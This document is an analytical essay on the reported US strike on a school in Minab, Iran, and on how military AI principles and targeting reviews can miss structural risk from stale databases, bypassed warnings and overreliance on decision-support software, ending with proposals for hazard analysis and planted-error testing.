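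The military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site, an official told the Associated Press (2026), and by 11 March its preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Investigators had nearly finished months earlier, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg. The elections have passed, and the findings still appear to be unpublished.

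### The building and its record

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iran later separated it from the base and converted it to civilian use, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. This stage of the case is the best documented because outsiders can check it. Satellite images show new walls and a separate entrance. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school had been online for years, and the UN mission found no sign of military use.

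Accounts differ on whether the school stood inside the compound or beside it, and that ambiguity may help explain the error. If a database stores a compound as one object with one outline, a school later walled off from the rest of the compound stays inside that outline until someone redraws it.

The missiles probably hit where they were aimed, so the search for the cause moves from their guidance back to the target list. Human Rights Watch's Akshaya Kumar told The American Prospect (2026) that every building in the complex seemed to have been hit in a similar way to the school next to it. Reuters counted at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. Kumar's conclusion that someone aimed at the school is an inference from this pattern, but it fits what officials told The Washington Post (2026) about a probable intelligence error on the target list.

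Most of the evidence about the database entry comes from anonymous sources. Officials have said that data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence, showed the school building as part of the base. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting in a letter to Hegseth that one analyst had questioned this as early as 2019. If that is right, someone noticed the problem about seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

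One reason may be that few people were looking at Iran's navy. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, which Trump then made a top priority of the war. A record that had been unimportant for years could therefore become important without anyone rechecking it.

In March, investigators did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The remedy depends on which of two things happened. If the DIA never corrected its entry, it needed more analysts or a rule requiring someone to recheck it. If the DIA did correct the entry but Central Command still had an older copy, a shared platform such as Maven should prevent that kind of failure.

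### The warnings and the last review

CNN reported in July that some of the military's most important databases carried warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. According to the report, senior commanders overrode the warnings and then approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Three sources described repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

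This is the most important claim in the case, because it would mean that the age of the data did not go unnoticed. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a second-hand account of CNN's story, describes the warnings as automated. If they were, one piece of software worked as intended and people overrode its warnings.

How much the commanders are to blame depends partly on how many targets carried a warning. If only one entry in fifty had one, the warnings would have shown them which entries to check. If half the list did, they might have learned to ignore the warnings, and years of failure to maintain the list would be as much at fault. Even then, they would have known they were relying on old information.

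The next safeguard should have been the review just before the strike. Former military leaders described the usual practice to the news site Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The compound would have been a deliberate target on a list the United States had built over decades. Military lawyers would have examined that list and removed anything identified as a school. In the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers would have looked at the target again and sent any anomaly for a closer check by image-recognition software, which can compare old and new satellite pictures.

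These sources were explaining how such reviews normally work, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for the software check at Minab. Under the practice they described, reviewers ask for this comparison of old and new images only after they notice something odd, but the new wall looks odd only to someone who has seen the older image. The lawyers' check likewise protected a school only if an analyst had already labelled it as one, so everyone involved could do their job properly and still pass on the same mistake.

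The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called this more than negligence because, in its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The reported intelligence complicates the other accounts, which describe an old entry for a fixed building, because a report about a commander is usually recent and urgent.

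Both accounts could be true: the compound may have been on the list for years, and the report about the commander may have moved it to the first morning. But they support different criticisms, because a force has some reason to hurry its checks when it wants to catch a commander before he leaves, and very little when it is working through a list of old buildings. The unpublished inquiry should be able to establish which the staff believed they were doing.

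### Fewer people, more targets

The Pentagon had a programme meant to prevent such deaths. In August 2022 it published an action plan on civilian harm with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the plan in May 2026. Hegseth gutted the programme even though the top commanders he polled unanimously objected, according to ProPublica reporting that one of its journalists discussed in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

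It is much harder to show that the cuts caused the deaths in Minab. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat from this work contributed to more civilian casualties. But current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have helped to prevent the deaths in Minab. They were more confident that it would have brought openness and an immediate inquiry afterwards. This modest claim is persuasive because it comes from people with good reason to defend their programme. To help prevent the deaths, a larger team would have had to be checking this compound with current images, and someone would have had to be willing to listen.

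The pace of the opening day is better established. The US government says its forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and CNN's sources directly link that rush to the bypassed warnings. Public evidence does not show how long anyone spent on the Minab compound.

The approval is the stage we know least about. CNN's sources say that senior commanders approved the strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His opinion fits everything else that officials have said.

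Even if an officer approved the strike, that would settle little. If he saw only an entry marked as a military building, he had no way to find the error, like Major Allen. If he also saw the warning, he knew enough to ask for a new image but didn't.

### The dispute over AI

People suspected AI within days, partly because the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic but was still using its model Claude in the war. The New York Times reported in March that officials investigated whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concluded early on that Claude was unlikely to be the main cause and that human error was the key factor.

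Albergotti's sources went further and blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. They said the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound was fixed and already on file. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school.

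That may be true of what the technology can do, but the military already had image-comparison software and the strike still happened. Software that could have spotted a wall can't protect a school unless someone sets it to examine the site. Albergotti quotes Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early days, warning that relying too much on machines risks "short-circuiting critical human review."

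In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says the investigation named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline overstates this, since overreliance on AI is one of four causes and the Pentagon has published no such finding. EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

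"Recommended" could mean different things. Maven might have analysed images and independently classified the building as a military site. Or it might have ranked the old DIA entry and shown it to a planner with a suggested weapon. In that case the recommendation contained no new evidence about the building, but a busy officer could easily have taken it as confirmation. That would be overreliance on AI even though a person had made the original mistake.

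The March and September accounts therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources mainly explained where the false information came from, while Bloomberg's list also covers why nobody stopped it. Bloomberg's sources had the advantage of six more months and, apparently, of involvement in the review. But both groups were anonymous and may have had reasons to shift the blame. A command that ignored warnings looks better if software was partly responsible, and people who work with the software may prefer to blame the analysts.

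The military probably has records that could settle much of this.

| Record | Would support "people and stale data" | Would support "overreliance on AI" |
|---|---|---|
| History of the target entry | Staff listed the building and put it on the first day's list themselves | Software added the building or moved it up the list |
| Access logs | Reviewers studied it for as long as they would a target prepared by hand | Reviewers accepted the recommendation in seconds, or never opened the images |
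| Warning logs | Commanders saw the warning and overrode it | The recommendation reached reviewers without the warning |
| Staffing papers | The Pentagon cut reviewers for unrelated reasons | The Pentagon cut reviewers because it expected software to do their work |

The rows could support different conclusions about AI's role. For example, staff might have listed the building years ago, and reviewers might have accepted it in seconds because it appeared on Maven's screen.

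### Would it have happened anyway?

The false entry would still have existed without any AI. American forces made this kind of mistake with older methods in May 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that staff had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency and that several databases still listed the embassy at its previous address. So there is very little reason to think that AI was necessary for a strike like the one on Minab.

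A force without AI might not have reached the school that morning. If planners had spread the first day's 1,000 targets over ten days in random order, the school would have had a one in ten chance of being hit on the first day. But planners do not choose at random, and a compound that served a presidential priority or seemed to hold a senior commander might have stayed near the top of the list. AI's contribution to the first day's total is also uncertain.

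The school had told parents to collect their children, and most of the children would probably have gone home by the afternoon. A delay of a few hours could therefore have saved most of the people who died, even if every reviewer had still mistaken the school for a barracks and the force had still destroyed it.

Using AI at a slower pace would have helped in the same way and also given reviewers more time. Time alone might not have exposed the error, since a reviewer could have spent an hour on the same old record. A slower pace still looks useful here because the warnings set out exactly what to do with the extra time.

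AI with an enforced re-check is the version most likely to have prevented the strike. The platform would have blocked the release of any target with an out-of-date entry until someone attached a recent image and a source from outside the original file. A reviewer who looked at this site could have found the wall, the entrance, the website and the business listing. The error was probably easier to discover from public information than most errors on a target list.

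There would also have been time for the check, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. At half an hour per target, 20 reviewers could have checked all 1,000 in about two 12-hour shifts. If software had first compared the images and picked out 100 sites that had changed, the same reviewers could have examined those in two and a half hours.

An enforced re-check could still have failed. The system might have stamped the old entry with the date someone copied it, making it look current. The reviewer might have seen a walled building beside a base and found nothing unusual. Above all, commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they received, and senior officers who can do that can often waive a rule too. Any workable rule also needs an exception for launchers about to fire, and a report that a commander is on the site is the kind of claim that would get a building treated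 as an exception. The rule would do the most good if each exception needed approval from someone who wasn't under pressure to find targets quickly.

People very probably created the false record, and a current, independent check would probably have exposed it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had been told they needed such a check. AI may have made the check easier to skip, by raising the pace or by making an old entry look like a new recommendation, but the published evidence does not show how much difference that made.

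By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same had one person acted differently. One commander who insisted on a re-check might have saved this school, but the other old entries could still have led to mistaken strikes. The Pentagon could find out whether the risk was structural by reviewing every target whose warning commanders bypassed and counting how many were not what the file said. If the school were the only one among several hundred, the strike would look like a terrible decision about one bad record. If there were twenty, the fault would lie in how the list reached the aircraft and ships that fired. Outsiders might never have heard of the other nineteen if those strikes hit empty buildings and killed no one.

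## Why principles and frameworks can miss structural risk

When American forces struck the school in Minab, the United States already had principles for military AI, a directive on autonomous weapons and a legal duty to verify its targets. Many other governments had endorsed similar texts, and diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Nearly all of these rules address a weapon, a piece of software or a person's conduct. A headquarters like the one in the earlier example could satisfy most of them, even though wrong strikes multiplied there after three offices each made a reasonable change.

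### Rules that start from the weapon

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets on their own and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions and retest them after changes. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

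The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it leaves out most of what an AI-DSS does. If Maven nominates the warehouse and an officer sends an aircraft to bomb it, the directive may apply to the bomb but not to the nomination. The directive's categories also depend partly on how forces are ordered to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

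The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to update it, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could exercise judgment.

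The Geneva talks also concern weapons. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 working on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers only systems that attack targets "without intervention by a human operator". It leaves out the warehouse strike because an officer approves it. The draft includes realistic testing, operator training and measures against automation bias. These would also help with an AI-DSS, but the draft applies them only to LAWS.

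In both cases, a military target can become civilian before the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raised this problem in August in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), using the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because these are much less likely to have become civilian. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. Even if governments had restored it, it would have covered only autonomous weapons, so staff could still have nominated the warehouse from an old record and sent a pilot to bomb it.

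The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, the two delegations also removed a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. That provision was probably the closest the draft came to regulating decision support.

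At the treaty's review conference in November, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia argued that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

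Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI-DSS counts as a "means or method of warfare". An AI-DSS doesn't fire anything, but one that ranks every building in a city for attack arguably changes how a force fights more than a new type of shell does.

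A review also covers only the version of the weapon that the reviewers saw. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. After a lawyer reviews an AI-DSS, the supplier may replace its language model within a month.

### Rules that start from AI

The broadest American text is the Defense Department's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020. They require its use of AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, whether the AI guides a missile or schedules repairs. NATO adopted six similar principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and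 more than 50 states have endorsed, turns much the same ideas into practical measures. These include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training that addresses automation bias, and testing throughout a system's life. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems.

The most detailed international text on decision support is the "Pathways to Action", produced in February 2026 at the third REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summit in A Coruña, Spain. The earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, produced a "Call to Action" and a "Blueprint for Action". Under the "Pathways to Action", AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) should "support, not replace" human judgment, and the degree of human involvement should take account of factors such as training and fatigue. States should consider risk assessments before using a system and update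 them as systems and operating conditions change. They should also keep audit trails, report incidents and test systems for defined uses.

Support for these texts has fallen. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, more than 50 countries endorsed the Hague text and more than 60 the Seoul one. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending in A Coruña signed the declaration there. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not among them. The American and Israeli armed forces, whose wartime use of AI-DSS is the best documented, have not accepted the text that deals with it most directly.

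The UN General Assembly has passed two resolutions on military AI, 79/239 and 80/58. They affirm that international law applies to it and encourage governments to exchange views, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries heavy fines, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes because member states keep responsibility for their own security. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a city council must still comply with the Act for the sale to the council.

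NSPM-11, the newest American text, replaced a Biden-era memorandum and requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The published text requires agencies to obtain the most advanced models "without delay" but sets no number of days; the 30-day rule is in the Pentagon's January memo. NSPM-11 also gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, ending on 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, which qualifies Kane and Chaudhry's criticism that nobody received the job of making AI reliable.

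| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it examines | Does it reach an AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US principles | The Defense Department, as policy | AI capabilities and the staff who build and use them | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department, as policy | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Mostly not |
| NATO principles | Allies, as a political commitment | AI applications and their users | Yes |
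| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, as a political commitment | Military AI capabilities | Yes |
| REAIM text of 2026 | 45 endorsing states, as a political commitment | AI capabilities throughout their lives | Yes |
| UN resolutions | Nobody | Military AI in general | Yes |
| Geneva text of September 2026 | Nobody | Lethal autonomous weapons | No |
| Article 36 reviews | Parties to the protocol, by treaty | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Disputed |
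| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies, by law | AI systems, according to their use | Not if its use is exclusively military |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies, by presidential order | AI systems and their suppliers | Yes |

### How every statement can be true while the risk rises

Someone who thinks these instruments miss structural risk could argue as follows:

1. The instruments attach duties to an identifiable system or person.
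2. Officials meet those duties by attesting, at a point of review, that the system or person has certain properties.
3. Structural risk lies in the relations between parts, and it shifts with volume, staffing and software versions.
4. So every attestation can be true while the risk of the whole pipeline rises.

The wording of NSPM-11 supports the first step. It defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required" without failure under given conditions, and it defines robustness, steerability and controllability as properties of a system too. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss" in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks. If the software correctly retrieves an outdated entry for the warehouse and an officer approves the strike, the death of everyone in the food queue might not count as an AI incident, because nothing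 in the software has degraded and no data has been lost. The published memorandum uses "AI incident response" only in its list of definitions, so the effect of this definition will depend on the policies agencies write.

Points of review are easiest to see in Directive 3000.09, which requires approval before development and again before fielding. Reviewing parts separately leaves many combinations of them unexamined. Suppose a pipeline has six software components and its sites use three approved versions of each. The components can then combine in 3⁶ = 729 ways. Every component is certified, but testers are unlikely to have tried more than a few of the combinations. Most combinations may be harmless, since many updates don't affect other components. But a new ranking model designed to use collection dates could perform badly with an older database that supplies import dates, even though each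 worked well with the component it was tested with.

The third step has a mathematical basis. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of errors, as in the earlier example, the share that gets past all three could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Testing each reviewer separately, however thoroughly, does not narrow this range because it does not show how often all three miss the same errors. Even if each reviewer's certificate is accurate, the error rate of the whole review can therefore remain almost unknown.

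Changes in volume and staffing can also raise risk while attestations stay true. If the software produces ten times as many nominations and 2% are still wrong, the error rate is unchanged but there are ten times as many wrong nominations. Similarly, it can remain true that officers have completed their training after half of them leave and the rest check twice as many targets. Together, these points support the fourth step, which is only that honest attestations and rising risk are compatible. Determining how often they occur together would require evidence from real headquarters.

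### Applying the five US principles to one outdated database

In the warehouse example, a food charity moved in two months ago, but the headquarters' database still lists the building as a rocket store. The nominating software, the targeteer, the validation board and the lawyer all rely on that database. An imaginary assessor can test the five principles of 2020 by applying them to this case.

The "responsible" principle requires staff to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The assessor finds a named officer for every step, and each can show what they checked. For example, the lawyer looked up the building, found no protected status and signed. But no step includes checking whether all these officers used the same source, so nobody is assigned to do it.

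The principle "Equitable" requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in AI. The developers have tested the image-recognition software on towns in every region and found that it recognises lorries equally well in all of them. But analysts recheck the records on the north, where the enemy's missiles are, every month, and have not rechecked those on the south for years. Civilians in the south are in more danger because of where the agency has directed its analysts, and a test of the software would not reveal this. The reported neglect of records on Iran's navy before the Minab strike would likewise have put civilians near naval sites in more danger.

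The "traceable" principle comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires that relevant staff understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. The assessor clicks on the recommendation and follows a complete trail to database entry 4471. The trail shows where the claim came from, but not whether it is still true. If the assessor had also traced the targeteer's and the lawyer's checks, they would have led to the same entry. Traceability can therefore reveal the shared source if someone compares the trails.

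The "reliable" principle requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, and staff to test its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Suppose testers ask the software to identify 1,000 buildings and mark its answers against the database. The software matches 990 entries and scores 99%, but 50 of those 1,000 entries are wrong. Its true accuracy is then between 94% and 96%, depending on whether its ten disagreements with the database were mistakes or corrections. The testers mark the software right when it calls the warehouse a rocket store, and would have marked it wrong if it had recognised the food queue.

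"Governable" systems must fulfil their intended function, be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and have an off switch in case they behave in unintended ways. The headquarters has tested its off switch, but no one has reason to use it because the software behaves as its designers intended. After the strike, the damage-assessment program compares the ruins with entry 4471 and records the destruction of a rocket store, so an unintended consequence looks like a success from inside the pipeline.

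The pipeline passes all five on a narrow reading, but a stricter assessor could fail it on at least three, and both readings are defensible. The stricter assessor could argue that data sources aren't open to audit if nobody can see that they are the same, that a test scored against wrong answers doesn't measure reliability, and that a system can't detect unintended consequences using only its own records.

 

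The principles allow an assessor to ask whether the checks share a source but do not require it, so the result depends on the assessor.

### Four replies to the argument

One reply is that several texts already cover a system's whole life, so it is out of date to describe review as a single event. The American and NATO principles both require testing throughout the life cycle. The ICRC urged the Geneva experts to keep duties that included testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) also discusses life-cycle oversight as a way to reduce the risks.

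This reply weakens the second step of the argument considerably. Repeated testing would catch a model whose accuracy declines, and it might catch the ranking model built for a different kind of date. It weakens the first step less, because the testing usually follows a single system through its life. Three offices could each monitor their own system from design to retirement and still not notice that one of them had merged the databases the others' checks depended on, and the merger may not even count as a change to an AI system.

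The REAIM text comes closest to covering structural risk. It provides for updating risk assessments as "operational environments" evolve, so a headquarters could treat a tenfold rise in nominations or the loss of half its reviewers as a reason to reassess. The same provision mentions "emergent behaviours", which could include effects that appear only when systems work together. A government that applied these phrases fully would be assessing structural risk, even if it didn't use that term. But the text asks states only to "consider" such assessments, and doesn't specify which changes should trigger a new one.

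A second reply is that the law of war requires a force to take precautions, including verifying the target, whatever tools it uses. Additional Protocol I also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. A commander who bombs the food store can't use the software's valid certificate as a defence. The duty of constant care could also cover how a headquarters organises its checks, since that is part of how it conducts operations.

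This is a strong argument that military AI does not operate in a legal vacuum. The four-step argument concerns instruments written for AI and weapons, and it does not affect the general duty. In practice, though, investigators usually apply that duty after the event and to one attack at a time. They ask what the people involved knew and could feasibly have checked. In the earlier example, the share of strikes that were mistakes rose roughly 300-fold. An inquiry into a single wrong strike could find the officer at fault or excuse them without discovering that rise.

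Which precautions are feasible also depends on decisions that others made months before. An officer with three minutes and one database can do little to verify a target. Under Human Rights Watch's earlier argument that a force cannot excuse poor verification by pointing to time pressure it created, whoever set the pace would bear responsibility. If courts and military lawyers accepted this, the duty to take precautions would address structural risk much better than any of the AI principles.

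The third reply is that failures blamed on structure are often failures of compliance or resources. A force may have good rules and ignore them, or may lack the analysts to carry them out. New principles would not help with either. To check this, one can ask whether the harm would still have happened if everyone had followed the existing rules and had enough staff to do so. In the warehouse case it would have, as long as the rules let every reviewer rely on the database. At Minab it probably would not have, if commanders did override warnings to recheck old intelligence. Minab is therefore weaker evidence for the four-step argument than it may seem, though it is still good evidence that haste and old data are dangerous together.

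Resource problems are harder to separate from structural ones. If a headquarters has enough staff to review 100 nominations a day and then buys software that produces 1,000, a change elsewhere in the pipeline has left it short of reviewers. The purchasing office can still truthfully report that the software works, and the personnel office can truthfully report that every post is filled.

Defenders of the principles can answer that principles are meant to be general and that procedures supply the detail, as speed limits do for the duty to drive carefully. Targeting doctrine already sets out how staff should vet and validate a target, and in 2023 the Pentagon published a toolkit to help teams apply the five principles to their AI projects. The A Coruña text likewise calls on states to turn principles into doctrine, rules of engagement and interface design.

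This reply is right about what principles are for. The question is then whether the procedures address structural risk, which anyone with access to them can check. The Pentagon's toolkit works project by project, so it does not by itself lead a team to examine checks that belong to another office. The testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered could lead teams to examine them if they require agencies to test how models, databases and reviewers perform together, and to repeat the test when volume or staffing changes. The four-step argument would then no longer hold for the agencies that use those methods. The memorandum provides for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not learn whether they include these requirements.

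A military force can therefore satisfy most existing principles and frameworks without looking for structural risk. The principles don't prevent a careful force from finding that risk, however, and the law of war may already require it to look.

### Gaps in scope, detection and enforcement

Principles and frameworks can fail in three ways, and fixing one may not help with the others. A scope gap exists when a rule does not apply to the activity that causes the harm. A detection gap exists when the rule applies but the checks it requires would not reveal the danger. An enforcement gap exists when someone has found the danger, or could easily have found it under the rule, but nobody is required to act.

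The main weakness of Directive 3000.09, the Geneva text and the EU AI Act on decision support is a gap in their scope. Governments have reasons to limit the scope. Weather forecasts and spreadsheets of fuel stocks also support military decisions, and a directive that sent every such program to senior officials would overload them with paperwork. The boundary could instead depend on function and include any software that nominates, ranks or verifies targets. That would cover Maven's targeting functions but not its supply data, although an ammunition shortage can also affect which targets a force chooses.

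Extending the Pentagon's directive to AI-DSS would not have saved the people at the warehouse, because engineers would have tested the nominating software against the same database and senior officials would have approved it. This is the detection gap, and the five principles, NATO's principles and the Political Declaration all have it to some degree. Of the three gaps, it is the hardest to notice from outside, because the headquarters' records are complete and everyone who signed them was telling the truth.

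Enforcement depends on who can waive a rule and what happens to those who break it. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration contain no penalties. When the Geneva experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated that the report's elements do not create new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties to the convention, a majority, that support negotiating binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any party can block them. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, but the Secretary of War can rewrite it, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive some internal requirements.

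American senators have tried to put some of these rules into law. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over the use of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) discusses the committee's work in the context of Hegseth's order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. A statute would be harder to waive than a directive, but it would not close the detection gap, since the officer who approved the warehouse strike had full authority over it.

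The distinction also changes what to conclude from a particular disaster. If the reports about Minab are right, the warnings about old intelligence worked, and the most urgent remedy is to hold commanders accountable for bypassing them. If an inquiry instead found that no warning had reached anyone, the Pentagon would need checks that use a separate source. In either case, a treaty on autonomous weapons, however strict, would not have applied to the strike if a person approved it, as officials have indicated.

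## How a whole decision pipeline could be assessed

Closing the detection gap requires examining how the software, databases and reviewers work together. The aviation industry has tested versions of most of the methods that could help. Armed forces have tried some of them in other areas, but there is little public evidence that they use them on AI targeting.

### Hazard analysis that starts from interactions

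Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and co-author of the Black Hawk study described earlier, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every part works. A reliability study asks how often each component fails. STPA instead looks at how people and machines give instructions, receive feedback and act on what they believe is happening. A team could apply it to the warehouse in four steps:

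1. **Name the loss and the hazard.** The loss is the death of civilians in an attack on a building that is not a military objective. The hazard is that the headquarters orders a strike using outdated information.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who can instruct whom and what feedback they get. The validation board controls the target list, the commander controls the strike, and both learn about the building from one database.
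3. **Ask how each instruction could be unsafe.** The commander might approve a strike after the charity has moved in, or fail to approve one on a launcher about to fire at the port. The commander might also approve a strike before a new image arrives, or lift a hold on a target too soon.
4. **Work out why a competent person might do this.** The commander approves the strike because the database lists a rocket store. The entry is out of date because the analyst who saw the food queue recorded it in another system.

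The team can then set a requirement without knowing how often anything fails. For example, it can require that any change an analyst records must reach every database that feeds the target list.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage, describes this kind of gap at Minab. American analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. If that is right, a team drawing the control structure could have found the missing connection years before the strike.

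The US Missile Defense Agency used an early version of STPA on its missile-defence system. According to Leveson, the analysts found so many ways the system could launch an interceptor by mistake that the agency delayed deployment and testing for six months to fix them. Besides leading to such delays, the method requires skilled people's time and access to every office involved. It doesn't produce an error rate, and the team has to revise its diagram whenever someone merges two databases.

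### Planting errors and counting how many reach approval

A headquarters can measure its error rate by planting mistakes and seeing who catches them. Some airport X-ray scanners already test screeners this way, by inserting the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of an ordinary bag. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

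In a hypothetical exercise, a headquarters copies 1,000 target files and plants errors in 100 of them. In 50 of those 100, the organisers change only the software's recommendation, so the shared database still contradicts it. In the other 50, they change the database too. A targeteer and a lawyer then review every file.

| What the organisers changed | Errors planted | Targeteer missed | Lawyer missed | Both missed | Expected if their misses were unrelated |
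|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommendation and database | 50 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 18 |

Testing each reviewer separately would show only that each missed 40 of the 100 errors. Comparing their results shows that both missed the same 30 errors, 28 of which came through the database. The headquarters should therefore give one reviewer a separate source before it pays for more training.

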